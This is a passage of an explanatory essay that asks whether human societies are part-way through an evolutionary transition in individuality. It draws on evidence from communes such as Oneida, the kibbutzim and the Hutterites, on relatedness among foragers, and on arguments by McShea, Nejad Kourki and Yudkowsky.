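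Competition can also benefit the group if rules block its harmful forms. Bakers who are forbidden to sabotage their rivals have to attract customers with better or cheaper bread. Powers and colleagues stress that markets work only where institutions protect property and limit the harm traders do to others. Since private interests can benefit the group under such rules, a society that removed them might be worse off.

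But those who divide power among themselves can still keep it from everyone else. After someone in a mob stabbed Venice's doge, the elected head of state, to death in 1172, the city's leading families tightened their control over his successors. They later chose each doge through a series of lotteries and votes that made it hard for one faction to fix the result, and in 1355 they beheaded a doge who had plotted to seize full power. The republic lasted until 1797, much longer than most monarchies of its time. But in 1297 the families on its Great Council had largely closed membership to newcomers, and for the next five centuries they kept most high offices for their descendants.

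## What happened when communities tried to abolish private interests?

Courts, taxes and rival officials restrain private interests, but people still have their own property, careers and families. Some communities have tried to do without these. A commune whose members share everything they own and earn is a deliberate attempt to create a group with almost no internal conflict, which West and colleagues require before they count a group as an individual.

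| Community | What members shared | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneida, New York | Property, work, child-rearing and sex | 1848–1881 | Quarrels over sex and leadership, and hostility from outside |
| Shakers, United States | Property, work and child-rearing, with no sex at all | Since 1787 | Too few converts, though a handful of members remain |
| Israeli kibbutzim | Property, work and income, and in most of them child-rearing | Since 1910 | Most gave up equal pay after a debt crisis, but the communities survive |
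| Hutterites, now in North America | Property, work and meals, but not marriage | Since 1528, with long gaps | Still growing |
| Chinese people's communes | Land and work, and for a time meals | 1958 to the early 1980s | The government returned farming to households |

### Oneida and the Shakers

The preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded the Oneida Community in 1848, and it grew to about 300 people. He taught that exclusive love was as selfish as private property. Under his system of "complex marriage", every man was the husband of every woman, and the community separated couples who became too attached. Small children moved into a communal house, where adults discouraged mothers from favouring their own. From 1869 the leaders decided who could have children together. Members had 58 children under this scheme, and Noyes fathered about ten of them.

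Competition over reproduction therefore continued at Oneida, but one man had a great deal of control over the outcome, much as in the despotic societies that Laura Betzig studied. In the 1870s younger members wanted to choose their own partners, older men disputed Noyes's authority over sexual relations, and many people objected to his son as the next leader. Local clergymen were also campaigning against the community. Noyes fled to Canada in 1879 because he feared arrest, and the members gave up complex marriage two months later. Many soon married. In 1881 they turned the community into a company and divided the shares according to what each person had brought and how long they had served. Its businesses were doing well, so poverty does not explain the break-up.

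The Shakers avoided such quarrels by giving up sex. They followed Ann Lee, who came to America from England in 1774, and they began to pool their property in 1787. Men and women lived in the same large houses but in separate quarters, and parents who joined gave up any special claim to their children. By the 1840s there were several thousand Shakers in villages from Maine to Kentucky. But every new member had to come from outside, and most of the orphans they raised left as adults. Converts became rarer over the century, and only one village, in Maine, still has any members. A beehive can survive with workers that do not breed because its queen replaces them, but the Shakers had no equivalent of a queen.

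### Do strict communes last longer?

Religious communes have usually outlived secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reports that, among 143 American communes founded between 1776 and 1900, 63 per cent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. The difference was proportionally larger over twenty years in a sample of 200 communes studied by the anthropologist Richard Sosis, where about 39 per cent of the religious ones survived, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

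One explanation for why religious communes outlasted secular ones is that they demanded more of their members. People who only want free board and lodging are less likely to join if they have to give up meat, alcohol or contact with relatives. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, using records of the constraints and rituals that each one imposed. The religious communes had more than twice as many of these requirements as the secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number made no difference.

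Sosis thinks that people accept sacrifices more readily when they consider them sacred. Members of a secular commune can ask what a ban on coffee achieves and drop it if it achieves too little, but nobody can check whether the ban pleases God. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge similarly argued that religious communes can promise rewards in the next life instead of having to deliver them in this one, as secular communes must.

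Hardship may create commitment as well as reveal who already has it. Harvey Whitehouse's idea that shared suffering produces identity fusion would explain why strict communes hold together even if their requirements don't keep free-riders out. The nineteenth-century records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The correlation between strictness and longevity could also arise because long-lived communes had more time to add rules and left better records of them. If so, one might expect the same correlation among secular communes, but so few of those lasted long that it would be hard to detect.

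Modern evidence gives less support to the idea that religion and strictness help communes survive. Bader and colleagues found that 85 of 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory, or 19 per cent, had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes again survived more often than others, at 86 per cent against 78 per cent. But in an analysis of the 233 communes with full data, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Older and larger communes were more likely to survive, and the odds of survival were about two and a half times as high for communes that owned all their land as for those that did not. Joining fees and compulsory income-sharing made no significant difference.

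This is weaker evidence against an effect of religion than Bader and colleagues suggest. They still estimate that religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of survival of nonreligious ones. With only 233 communes, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Modern communes are also a poor test of strict ones, because only a quarter of those that answered the question about sharing income required it of their members.

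### What counts as a high failure rate?

Most communes failed, but most new businesses fail too, so the communes' failure may not show that people cannot live without private interests. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years, and about two-thirds within ten. By that standard, the secular communes of the nineteenth century did badly, but the religious ones did well. The comparison is rough because the businesses are modern and historians are more likely to know about communes that lasted.

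The modern survey has a similar problem. Bader and colleagues left out 96 of the 550 communes they began with because they could not trace them, though they thought many had probably folded. If all 96 had, the failure rate would be 33 per cent instead of 19. A directory published every few years also misses any commune that opens and closes between editions.

Communes also close for reasons unrelated to human nature. One in California closed because someone sold its land. Another closed when "personal and family demands" took up its key members' time, a problem closer to Oneida's. Counting failures doesn't separate these cases, so finding out who left a commune and why is more useful.

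### Equal shares in the kibbutz

The best evidence comes from Israel's kibbutzim. Young Jewish immigrants, most of them socialists from Eastern Europe, founded the first in 1910. By the mid-1990s there were 268, with about 120,000 members. Members owned everything in common, ate together and divided their income equally. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, the economist Ran Abramitzky asks how they kept this up for so long.

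He first explains equal sharing as a form of insurance. The founders did not know who would turn out to be talented or healthy, so equal shares protected everyone against bad luck. In some early settlements, malaria could keep half the workers in bed on a given day. But under equal sharing, highly productive members can earn more elsewhere, and everyone can slack at the others' expense.

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, sets out the first problem in a simple model. Suppose half of the members produce *H* a year and the other half produce the smaller amount *L*, and that each could earn the same amount in the city. Each member also gets a benefit worth *K* from the kibbutz's shared assets, which people lose if they leave. Under equal sharing, everyone receives (*H* + *L*)/2 + *K*, so the more productive members will stay only if

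*K* ≥ (*H* − *L*) / 2.

With invented figures of 140 for *H* and 60 for *L*, the shared assets must be worth at least 40 to each member for the able to stay. If a crisis reduces their value to 20, the able receive 120 and will leave for the 140 they could earn in the city. The kibbutz can keep them by paying them 120 and the others 80. With the 20 from shared assets, the able then get 140 and the others 100, so the kibbutz keeps its members and some of its insurance but loses equality.

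Besides expressing an ideal, common ownership made leaving expensive, because members who left took only a modest sum with them. Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, describes other rules with the same effect. Members did not use cash, so they could not save. For many years the kibbutzim did not let them attend university, and from the 1970s they allowed subjects such as agronomy but not law, which would have been more useful in the city.

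These measures limited the loss of able people without stopping it. Abramitzky followed 1,577 kibbutz members between the 1983 and 1995 censuses, when all kibbutzim still shared equally, and 343 of them left. Members who had at least finished high school were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and those with highly skilled jobs were about 8 points more likely. Educated people were also more likely to leave other rural areas for the city, but the difference was larger among kibbutz members. People who joined a kibbutz in the same period had earned about 20 per cent less beforehand than those who did not join, even though the kibbutzim screened applicants. Overall, fewer people left kibbutzim than other rural areas, which suggests that the barriers worked.

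### Did they slack?

Kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews in all four censuses between 1961 and 1995. Neighbours were also workmates and met every day in the dining hall, so an idle member was hard to miss. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, but the atmosphere around him at dinner made him leave the next morning.

It is easier to see how long someone works than how well. In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim that still shared equally rated their community's work ethic lower, and its social atmosphere higher, than members of the least equal kibbutzim did. These kibbutzim may also have differed in other ways, so schools provide a better test. After kibbutzim began to link pay to earnings, their teenagers got higher grades and were less likely to drop out. Equal sharing seems to have weakened the motive to study, even in communities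 that had taught children the value of equal sharing for decades.

The size of a kibbutz made no difference to whether it kept equal pay. Abramitzky suggests that even the largest, with just over 1,000 members, were small enough for gossip to work.

### The crisis of the 1980s

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily because high inflation quickly reduced the real value of their debts. The government then brought inflation down and raised interest rates, which left the kibbutzim with loans they could not repay. In the 1990s a high-tech boom also increased what able members could earn outside the kibbutz. By 2004 only about 15 per cent of kibbutzim still divided income equally. Most of the others let members keep part of their earnings and pooled the rest as a safety net.

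The debts hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky test his model. The model predicted that richer kibbutzim would find it easier to keep equal pay, and they did. A typical kibbutz had a 12 per cent chance of keeping it, while one that was one standard deviation richer had a 24 per cent chance. Socialist conviction also helped, with a kibbutz one standard deviation more committed to socialism having a 23 per cent chance.

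Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology, because wealth alone explained 14 per cent of the differences in equality between kibbutzim and ideology alone only 6 per cent. But wealth and ideology had almost equal effects on whether a kibbutz kept fully equal pay. He also had to judge ideology from a kibbutz's political movement and its votes for socialist parties. These are much cruder measures than the credit rating he used for wealth, which makes the effect of ideology look smaller than it is. The evidence shows that conviction was not enough to preserve equality when it became expensive, but it does not show that conviction mattered little.

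### The children come home

The kibbutzim gave up communal child-rearing before most of them gave up equal pay. In the traditional system, children slept in a children's house from infancy and spent a couple of hours a day with their parents. The founders wanted to free women from housework and teach children to put the group first. Some people raised this way remembered it fondly, while others said it had harmed them.

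From the 1970s on, more and more parents demanded to have their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s the communal sleeping houses had closed. Bringing the children home required bigger family houses, which added to the debts. A 1994 study of 48 infants by the psychologist Abraham Sagi and colleagues gives some support to the parents' worries. About 80 per cent of those who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept in a children's house. The sample was small, but the two groups had similar care during the day, so the difference was probably due to where they slept.

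The change began when the kibbutzim were prosperous and their members still had equal incomes, so neither the debts nor the lure of high salaries can have started it. Oneida's parents had also gone back to ordinary families as soon as they could. In both cases people were less willing to share their children than their money, though two cases are not many.

### When nobody may leave

Abramitzky's model might suggest that a commune would do better to forbid people to leave. In 1958 China's government merged the country's farming cooperatives into people's communes averaging about 5,000 households and made membership compulsory. Grain output fell by about 15 per cent in 1959 and by a similar amount in 1960. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to over 40 million.

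The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that output collapsed because farmers had lost the right to withdraw from their collectives. In the earlier cooperatives, he thought, a hard-working household could take back its land if others slacked. Everyone knew the cooperative might then break up, which gave them a reason to work. This threat disappeared once nobody could withdraw.

Lin's best evidence is that, by his estimate, productivity stayed well below its earlier level until the government let households farm for themselves around 1980. The usual explanations for the fall are bad weather, bad policy and communes that were too large. If these had been the only causes, productivity should have recovered, because by 1962 the weather had improved, the government had reversed its worst policies, and small teams of 20 to 30 households were organising the work again.

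Critics, including the economist James Kung, doubted that the earlier cooperatives were really voluntary. The share of rural households in cooperatives rose from about one in seven in mid-1955 to more than nine in ten by the end of 1956, so officials probably pressured farmers to join. If farmers already could not leave freely in 1957, when harvests were still good, losing that freedom cannot explain the collapse.

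The theory is also less clear than it looks, because on some figures people who cannot leave should find it easier to cooperate. Suppose a farmer earns 12 a year if everyone works, 14 in a year when he alone slacks, 8 if the cooperative breaks up, and 5 if everyone stays and slacks. If his slacking would break up the cooperative, he will work as long as he values next year's income at least a third as much as this year's. If nobody can leave and his slacking would lead everyone else to slack, he has more to lose, so he will work even if he values next year's income only about a quarter as much.

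Lin's argument can survive this objection because the threat to leave is more believable than the threat to stop working. A household that leaves a failing cooperative immediately gets 8 instead of 5. People who stop working to punish a neighbour also hurt themselves, and in a commune of thousands of households the neighbour might not even notice. Being able to leave also limits the loss if cooperation does fail, since members can then get 8 rather than being stuck with 5.

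In 2005 Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang offered a rival explanation of the collapse itself. They attributed about 33 per cent of the fall in grain output to moving labour and other resources from farming to industry, and 28 per cent to the government seizing so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work well. On these estimates, poor incentives may have contributed to the disaster but were not its main cause. Lin's explanation is more plausible for the twenty years of low productivity that followed, although the government kept up other harmful policies then, such as making districts grow grain on unsuitable land.

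### The Hutterites

A commune that lets people leave freely may lose its most able members, while one that forbids them to leave removes a check on slacking. The Hutterites, a Protestant group that began sharing property in Moravia in 1528 and moved to North America in the 1870s, have found a position in between. About 50,000 now live in more than 500 farming colonies, mostly on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States.

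Hutterites can leave, and many young men do for a time, but leaving is hard. Most finish school at about fifteen, and those who leave get no share of the colony's property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this rule against members a Manitoba colony had expelled for joining another church. Ex-members also lose daily contact with nearly everyone they know. The kibbutzim used similar barriers, but their young people met other Israelis in the army at eighteen and learned what life outside offered.

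When a Hutterite colony reaches about 150 people, it divides, which limits what Gregory Johnson called scalar stress. Hutterites often explain that a larger colony has too few responsible jobs for its men, so some become idle and others form factions. The colony saves for years to buy land and build a second one. Its families then form two groups of similar size, each with a preacher. In many colonies everyone packs, and the groups draw lots at the last moment to decide which will go. Because nobody knows where they will end up, everyone has a reason to make the new colony as good as the old one.

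Hutterite colonies pool less than Oneida or the early kibbutzim did. Couples marry for life and live in their own apartments. Small children spend the day in a colony kindergarten but sleep at home. When a colony divides, close relatives usually try to stay together. The Hutterites also never had to rely on converts, because women had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century, though they now have far fewer.

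Even the Hutterite record includes failures, and the colonies' members were largely self-selected. Hutterites gave up common property for most of the eighteenth century before 1762, and again for forty years from 1819. Of the roughly 1,300 who came to America in the 1870s, only about 400 settled in colonies. The others took farms of their own, and most of their descendants eventually joined ordinary Mennonite churches.

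## What keeps human societies from becoming individuals?

The Hutterites who gave up colony life in the 1870s could buy farms, marry and raise children, but a cell that leaves a human body soon dies, as does a worker ant that leaves her nest. Cells and worker ants that stay also have little to gain by competing with the other members, mainly because bodies and insect colonies reproduce very differently from human societies.

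### Starting again from one cell

Every animal body grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells are clones. Mutations still arise as cells divide, and some produce "cheats", cells that multiply in ways that harm the body. If 1 per cent of an animal's cells were cheats and each of its young began as a random sample of 100 cells, only 37 per cent of the young would start without cheats (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). In the rest, cheats would multiply among the normal cells. If each young animal began as one cell instead, 99 per cent would start without cheats and the other 1 per cent would consist entirely of them. Those all-cheat bodies would work badly and leave few descendants, so selection between bodies would remove the mutation.

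New human societies usually begin with a large group from an old one. A Hutterite colony of 150 people sends about half of them to found a new one. If one person in a hundred always shirked, more than half of these founding groups would include at least one shirker.

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, describes a model by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson in which a group with only a few specialised breeders is likely to produce young free of defective members. Reproducing through a single cell can have the same effect. Among the thousands of social and colonial species Simpson surveyed, corals have no specialised breeders and almost no division of labour. Bryozoans, tiny water animals that also live in colonies, have specialised breeders as well as members that specialise in feeding or defence. McShea infers that reproductive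 specialisation comes first and helps the other kinds evolve.

### Monogamy and permanent castes

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argued that when insect castes first evolved, lifetime monogamy had much the same effect as colony members being clones would have had. Monogamy makes siblings as valuable to a helper as her own young, so even a small advantage in raising siblings favours helping if it lasts for many generations.

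In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues tested Boomsma's idea by comparing 267 species of bees, wasps and ants from eight lineages that had become eusocial independently. In all eight, the ancestral females had mated with a single male. Many solitary bees and wasps also mate only once, which makes this result less surprising. But queens that mate with many males turned up only in lineages whose workers can no longer mate and start colonies themselves.

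Permanent castes matter because they remove a worker's option to leave and start her own nest. While she has that option, a fall in relatedness may make leaving the better choice. Once workers have lost it, relatedness can fall without breaking up the colony, as it has in honeybees. Queens and workers can also become far more different, because neither needs to be able to do the other's job. Bernadou, Kramer and Korb (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects*, report that queens of one genus of fungus-growing termites can live for more than 20 years and lay 20,000 eggs a day.

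Bernadou and colleagues consider a transition complete only when workers are fully sterile. By this standard, honeybees have not completed it, because their workers can still lay eggs. Where workers are sterile, the queen is the colony's germ line, producing the next generation as egg and sperm cells do in an animal.

A separate germ line keeps most cells from benefiting by cheating. A liver cell that multiplies out of control gains nothing in the long run, because its descendants die with the body. In rare cases, a cell can benefit from harming the body because its descendants can spread to other bodies. Tasmanian devils, for example, suffer from a facial cancer that spreads when they bite one another. The cancer has outlived the animal it came from by decades, and it kills nearly every devil it infects.

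Some complex organisms lack a strict germ line. Many plants do not set one aside early in life, and thorough policing could in theory remove the gain from cheating without one. But human societies have no germ line at all, because almost any small group of men and women could found a new society.

### Who lives in a forager camp?

Humans are not strictly monogamous. According to *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans*, about 17 per cent of human societies enforce monogamy by law. In about 80 per cent, some men have several wives, although most marriages in any society are monogamous. Widowed and divorced people also remarry, so many children have half-siblings. Even perfect monogamy would align interests only within a family, and a society contains many families.

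Foragers live in small groups, so one might expect them to live mostly with relatives. In 2011 Kim Hill and colleagues examined who lived with whom in 32 foraging societies. Parents, children, brothers and sisters generally made up less than 10 per cent of a band. Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, give more exact figures for 271 adults among the Agta, who forage in the northern Philippines. Average relatedness was 0.074 between adults in the same camp and 0.01 across the population, much as in other foragers. Under Hamilton's rule, the benefit of an act of help must exceed its cost by a factor of 1/*r*:

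| Who helps whom | Relatedness | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of one body | 1 | 1 |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | 2 |
| Honeybee workers whose queen had ten mates | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| First cousins | 0.125 | 8 |
| Adults in an Agta camp, on average | 0.074 | 13.5 |
| Agta adults in general, on average | 0.01 | 100 |

People can of course single out their close relatives for help, but that favours the family and not the camp.

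Relatedness in camps is low because couples may live with either spouse's relatives. Suppose a woman and her husband camp with her brother and his wife, and the brother's wife invites her own sister and the sister's husband. Only two of the 15 pairs among these six adults are siblings, so their average relatedness is 1/15, or 0.067. This is close to the Agta figure, even though everyone in the camp has family there.

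Such neighbours still help one another a great deal. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports that siblings and unrelated campmates are the two groups most involved with children among the Agta and the BaYaka foragers of central Africa. The best predictor of whether Agta adults looked after an unrelated child was whether the favour was returned. Trading favours can work very well, but each family still has its own interests and a reason to check that the others do their share.

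These figures raise doubt about Stearns's suggestion that farming held back a transition by making people less related to those around them. If foragers were already so distantly related, farming can't have reduced relatedness by much, though it did enlarge the groups. Today's foragers may differ from ancient ones, and the Agta have long traded with farmers. But in 2017 Martin Sikora and colleagues sequenced the genomes of four people buried about 34,000 years ago at Sunghir, in Russia. None were more closely related than second cousins, including two children who shared a grave.

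### A stake in one's own children

An Agta woman's relatedness to her own child is 1/2. Her relatedness to an average campmate is 0.074, so her relatedness to that campmate's child is half that, or 0.037. One more child of her own therefore passes on as many of her genes as 13 or 14 more children among her campmates. Natural selection can favour taking food from the camp to raise that child, even if her campmates lose several of theirs. A sterile worker cannot benefit in this way because she cannot have offspring.

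It would matter less that everyone in a human society can reproduce if nobody could have more children than anyone else. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. A gene can then leave more copies only if the whole animal has more young. A society that fixed everyone's number of children would come closer to this arrangement. China limited many couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015, but some villagers hid births and some rich people paid the fines for extra children. In 2014 officials fined the film director Zhang Yimou about 7.5 million yuan for having three children.

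Few people try to have as many children as they can, as falling birth rates show. But parents still care more about their own children than about other people's, which is why the kibbutzim had to close their children's houses.

### Migrants, traders and fuzzy borders

Selection between groups could in principle outweigh these private interests if groups differed enough. According to Waring and Wood's summary, Stearns argued in 2007 that human groups probably don't, because migration makes them genetically alike and trade makes them depend on one another. He suggested that the transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy" (quoted in McShea).

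The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how little migration this takes. Suppose many groups of equal size each receive *M* migrants per generation for a long time. The share of genetic variation that lies between groups then settles at about

*F* = 1 / (1 + 4*M*).

Putting this into the earlier condition for a costly trait to spread, *A* / *L* > (1 − *F*) / *F*, gives

*A* / *L* > 4*M*.

The group's advantage must be more than four times the individual's loss with one migrant per generation, and more than 40 times with ten. This threshold does not depend on group size. Ten newcomers are a smaller share of a nation than of a tribe, but chance also makes large groups diverge more slowly, and the two effects cancel. The formula is only a guide, because real groups differ in size and take most of their migrants from nearby, but ten marriages per generation with outsiders is very few for any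 human group.

Migration also separates a member's fate from the group's, both in people and in bacteria that live inside animals. Bacteria that can pass only from a host to its offspring share the host's fate, as mitochondria do, but those that can move to a new host lose less by harming the old one. West and colleagues point out that in a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner accompanied the loss of the ability to spread between unrelated hosts.

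Trade weakens competition between groups in another way. Southern Mesopotamia has hardly any metal, building stone or good timber, so the people of Uruk had to get them from elsewhere. Destroying their suppliers would have hurt Uruk too. They also depended on more than their own city, which complicates Carmel's claim that people had become inseparable from their society.

Szathmáry objects to calling this a biological transition because human groups do not last. Forager families may change camp several times a year, whereas a liver cell stays in one liver. Even settled people can end up in a different group. Someone born in Strasbourg in 1869 who lived there to 80 would have switched between France and Germany four times.

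### Too many memberships

According to Waring and Wood, the psychologist Selin Kesebir argues that humans are not superorganisms because their groups are fluid and each person can identify with several. She still finds the comparison useful for some features of human societies.

McShea argues that selection can shape a society only if its parts are better connected to one another than to anything outside it. Cells fit inside tissues and tissues inside organs, but human groups overlap. A woman may belong to a family, a workplace, a church and a tennis club that have no other member in common. Her family may be spread across several villages, and her trade association across several countries. If her employer goes bankrupt, her family and her church carry on, so no single group's success or failure decides what happens to her.

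McShea calls this impressionistic and would like data on who interacts with whom. Trade figures provide a rough check for countries. In 1995 the economist John McCallum found that Canadian provinces traded about 20 times as much with one another as with American states of similar size and distance. James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop later showed that his method greatly exaggerated the effect, and estimated that borders reduce trade between industrialised countries by 20 to 50 per cent. Countries therefore seem to be distinct things by McShea's definition, though their borders only partly separate them.

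Some memberships also matter more than others in a crisis. Europe's socialist parties had pledged before the First World War to resist a war between their countries, but in August 1914 the German party voted to fund Germany's war effort.

### Jobs that people can leave

McShea also compares how permanently cells and people specialise. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, but a firefighter can become a pianist. Jockeys tend to be small and basketball players tall because these jobs attract people who already have the right build, whereas a soldier ant grows into a different shape from her sisters. McShea grants that changing profession gets harder with age, that nobody has good data on how permanent human roles are, and that a flexible division of labour may be better than a permanent one.

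Members' flexibility can be good for a society and still keep it from becoming an individual. Unlike a muscle cell, which cannot live on its own, a surgeon who could earn a living elsewhere can demand more pay or leave, as the most able kibbutz members did.

Making occupations hereditary does not solve this problem. Many Indian castes had a customary occupation, and genetic studies show that some have married almost entirely among themselves for well over a thousand years. But each caste raised its own children, which gave it separate evolutionary interests from the other castes. In an insect colony, the castes are usually offspring of the same queen.

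### What culture can get round

Migration is the obstacle that culture best overcomes, since groups can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix. Wright's formula does not apply to a custom that migrants drop on arrival. Customs can also outlast the people who hold them. Stearns's point about migration and Szathmáry's about short-lived groups are therefore strong objections to a genetic transition but much weaker objections to a cultural one.

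Culture can even imitate a small founding party and a workforce that doesn't breed. The Cistercian monks founded their first house in 1098 and had more than 300 across Europe by the 1150s. They started each new monastery by sending out an abbot and twelve monks. Every house followed the same rule and used the same service books, and abbots regularly inspected the houses their own had founded. The monks took vows of celibacy, so they had no legitimate children to favour.

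Joining the Cistercian order did not stop men from competing. A monastic chronicler describes how lay brothers at Schönau, in Germany, plotted a revolt over their yearly supply of new boots. Every Cistercian came from a family outside the order and had inherited the appetites and ambitions that had served his ancestors. If some men were born better suited to monastic life than others, celibacy kept them from passing that on. A cultural group can change what its members learn, but it still depends on genes, which reach the next generation only through people who have children.

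Learned specialisation also stays reversible, because someone who has learned one trade can usually learn another. Culture also creates many overlapping memberships. With a few exceptions, the genes in a fertilised egg travel together and share a fate, but a person may get her language from her parents, her religion from a missionary and her method of making steel from a foreign textbook. Each of these can spread or disappear without the others. A belief can also win followers while it divides a country, as Protestantism did in sixteenth-century France.

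## Is "partial transition" the right description?

Calling humans "part-way" through a transition implies that the process that produced bodies and beehives has also acted on human societies, but has not gone as far. McShea doubts that societies are undergoing the same process. Nejad Kourki argues that the theory of transitions in individuality does not apply to societies, mainly because they rarely reproduce.

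### Lasting, growing and reproducing

Following the biologist Leigh Van Valen, McShea distinguishes three ways in which natural selection can favour something. A single-celled organism that can seal itself in a cyst may outlast its competitors. An aspen can spread across a hillside by sending up new stems from its roots, crowding out slower aspens even if none of them produces seeds. Or an organism can leave more offspring than others do, and the offspring inherit whatever made it successful.

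Biologists credit reproduction with complex adaptations such as the circulation of the blood. Each offspring is a new trial, so a large population tests many variants at once. Suppose one birth in a thousand brings a useful change. A species with a million births a year then gets a thousand useful changes a year. If each of the world's 200 or so countries gave rise to a new one every 200 years, there would be about one new country a year and one useful change every thousand years. An existing country can also change, but unless it reproduces or other countries copy it, an improvement spreads only as fast as that country grows.

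Human societies sometimes reproduce, as when a Hutterite colony divides or a European power founds a colony overseas. But McShea thinks most societies leave no offspring, and the successful ones mostly spread rather than reproduce. In plants, growth helps reproduction, because a bigger clone can produce more seeds. Nejad Kourki points out that this link is largely missing in human societies. A state that doubles its population does not usually found twice as many new states. The link is strongest in small communities that split when they get too big, but Carmel's case for a transition rests mainly on large states.

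Nejad Kourki builds his argument on this difference. A transition in individuality creates a new unit of selection, which he thinks must belong to a population of things that reproduce on their own. Societies mostly last or spread rather than reproduce, so he concludes that human history may contain major transitions in the broad sense but no transitions in individuality. The objection also applies to cultural group selection, since a group that takes over its neighbours' land and people grows but does not reproduce.

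One could relax the definition so that any cohesive group shaped by competition counts as an individual. Nejad Kourki answers that the theory would then explain much less, because a new individual needs to reproduce to accumulate adaptations. This is a good answer to anyone who, like Carmel, wants to carry over predictions from biology. But it does not rule out societies becoming highly organised in some other way, and Nejad Kourki accepts that this may have happened.

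The argument's factual claims are less secure than its logic. Nobody has systematically counted how often societies reproduce, grow or die out, and McShea calls his own judgement impressionistic. He would also want the same counts for organisms that have been through a transition.

### Do companies evolve?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) similarly argues that companies may inherit too little from their parent companies to evolve much, even though they seem to meet the requirements for evolution because they compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied, so a spin-off may not closely resemble its parent. If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so selection has little time to add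 one improvement to another.

DNA, by contrast, can copy itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it begin to spread.

Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, but this selection adds very little information to how companies are designed. If half of all companies fail in each round, ten rounds pick out one design in 1,024, which is enough information to specify about two letters of a company's rulebook. Yudkowsky concludes that the complicated features of companies come mainly from the people who design them.

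Institutions that are much older also owe a lot to human problem-solving. In *Did human culture emerge in a cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?*, Davison, Andersson and colleagues describe how people at Aşıklı Höyük, an early settlement in Anatolia, went from managing wild goats to keeping domesticated ones over more than a thousand years. Each solution led to new problems. Penning the goats inside the settlement, for example, protected them from predators but brought pests. Nobody planned the resulting herding economy, and it did not arise because communities with better versions replaced the rest.

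A complex institution can therefore develop within a single society that merely persists. So societies could have become complex even if selection among them was as slow as McShea thinks, but this also means their complexity isn't evidence that such selection took place.

Some organisations do copy themselves faithfully, as the Cistercians did with their monasteries, but selection cannot act among copies that are all alike. Yudkowsky makes the same point about imaginary machines that would multiply without evolving because they build exact copies of themselves.

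Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two good objections. Companies copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing, so ideas might evolve even if companies do not. Selection can also have large effects without producing anything complicated. If some states try to conquer their neighbours and others do not, a few centuries of war could leave mostly aggressive ones.

### What cells lose

McShea also compares the results of transitions. A cell that lives alone has to move, feed, defend itself and reproduce. The single-celled alga *Pedinella* has parts including two kinds of flagellum, tentacles and food vacuoles. A skin cell mostly has to hold on to its neighbours, because the blood brings its food. Cells in animals and plants have fewer kinds of internal parts than free-living cells, and some blood cells have no large internal parts. Mitochondria have lost many of the genes of their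 bacterial ancestors, and the workers of some social insects have no ovaries. McShea treats such losses as a sign that selection on the larger whole has removed parts that its members no longer need.

Human anatomy shows no loss as dramatic as these. A person is still physically able to survive alone in the wild, but as far as McShea knows, no human cell is. City-dwellers have lost many of their ancestors' skills, and McShea would count lost behaviours as well as lost organs. But a city child brought up among foragers would learn to forage, so this loss is reversible.

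Human societies may not have had enough time for this comparison to be fair. The volvocine algae have probably had more than 200 million years to divide their labour, while the first cities are less than 6,000 years old. The absence of lost parts in humans is therefore good evidence that a transition is not complete, but weak evidence that a slow or recent one is not under way.

One possible loss is in brain size. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly a thousand skulls and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They compared people with ants and suggested that people in complex societies could manage with smaller brains, which use less energy, because they could rely on knowledge that others held or had written down.

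In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no shrinkage over the past 30,000 years. More than half of the skulls came from the last century. Only 23 came from the period that mattered most, and these were from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, and that the open questions were when and why.

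Even if they are right, a smaller brain is not clearly a loss of parts. McShea counts the kinds of parts, and a brain can shrink without losing any of its regions. People in many places also became smaller after the last ice age, and smaller people tend to have slightly smaller brains. McShea mentions the shrinkage only in passing and considers it inconclusive.

McShea's four objections to the idea of a human transition, which include cross-cutting ties and reversible jobs, do not rule out a partial one. He compares humans with organisms in which selection has already produced a highly integrated whole, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility of a transition that has begun but is incomplete. Carmel and colleagues therefore overstate his claim when they present him as giving reasons to believe that a human transition has not happened, is not under way and is unlikely to happen soon.

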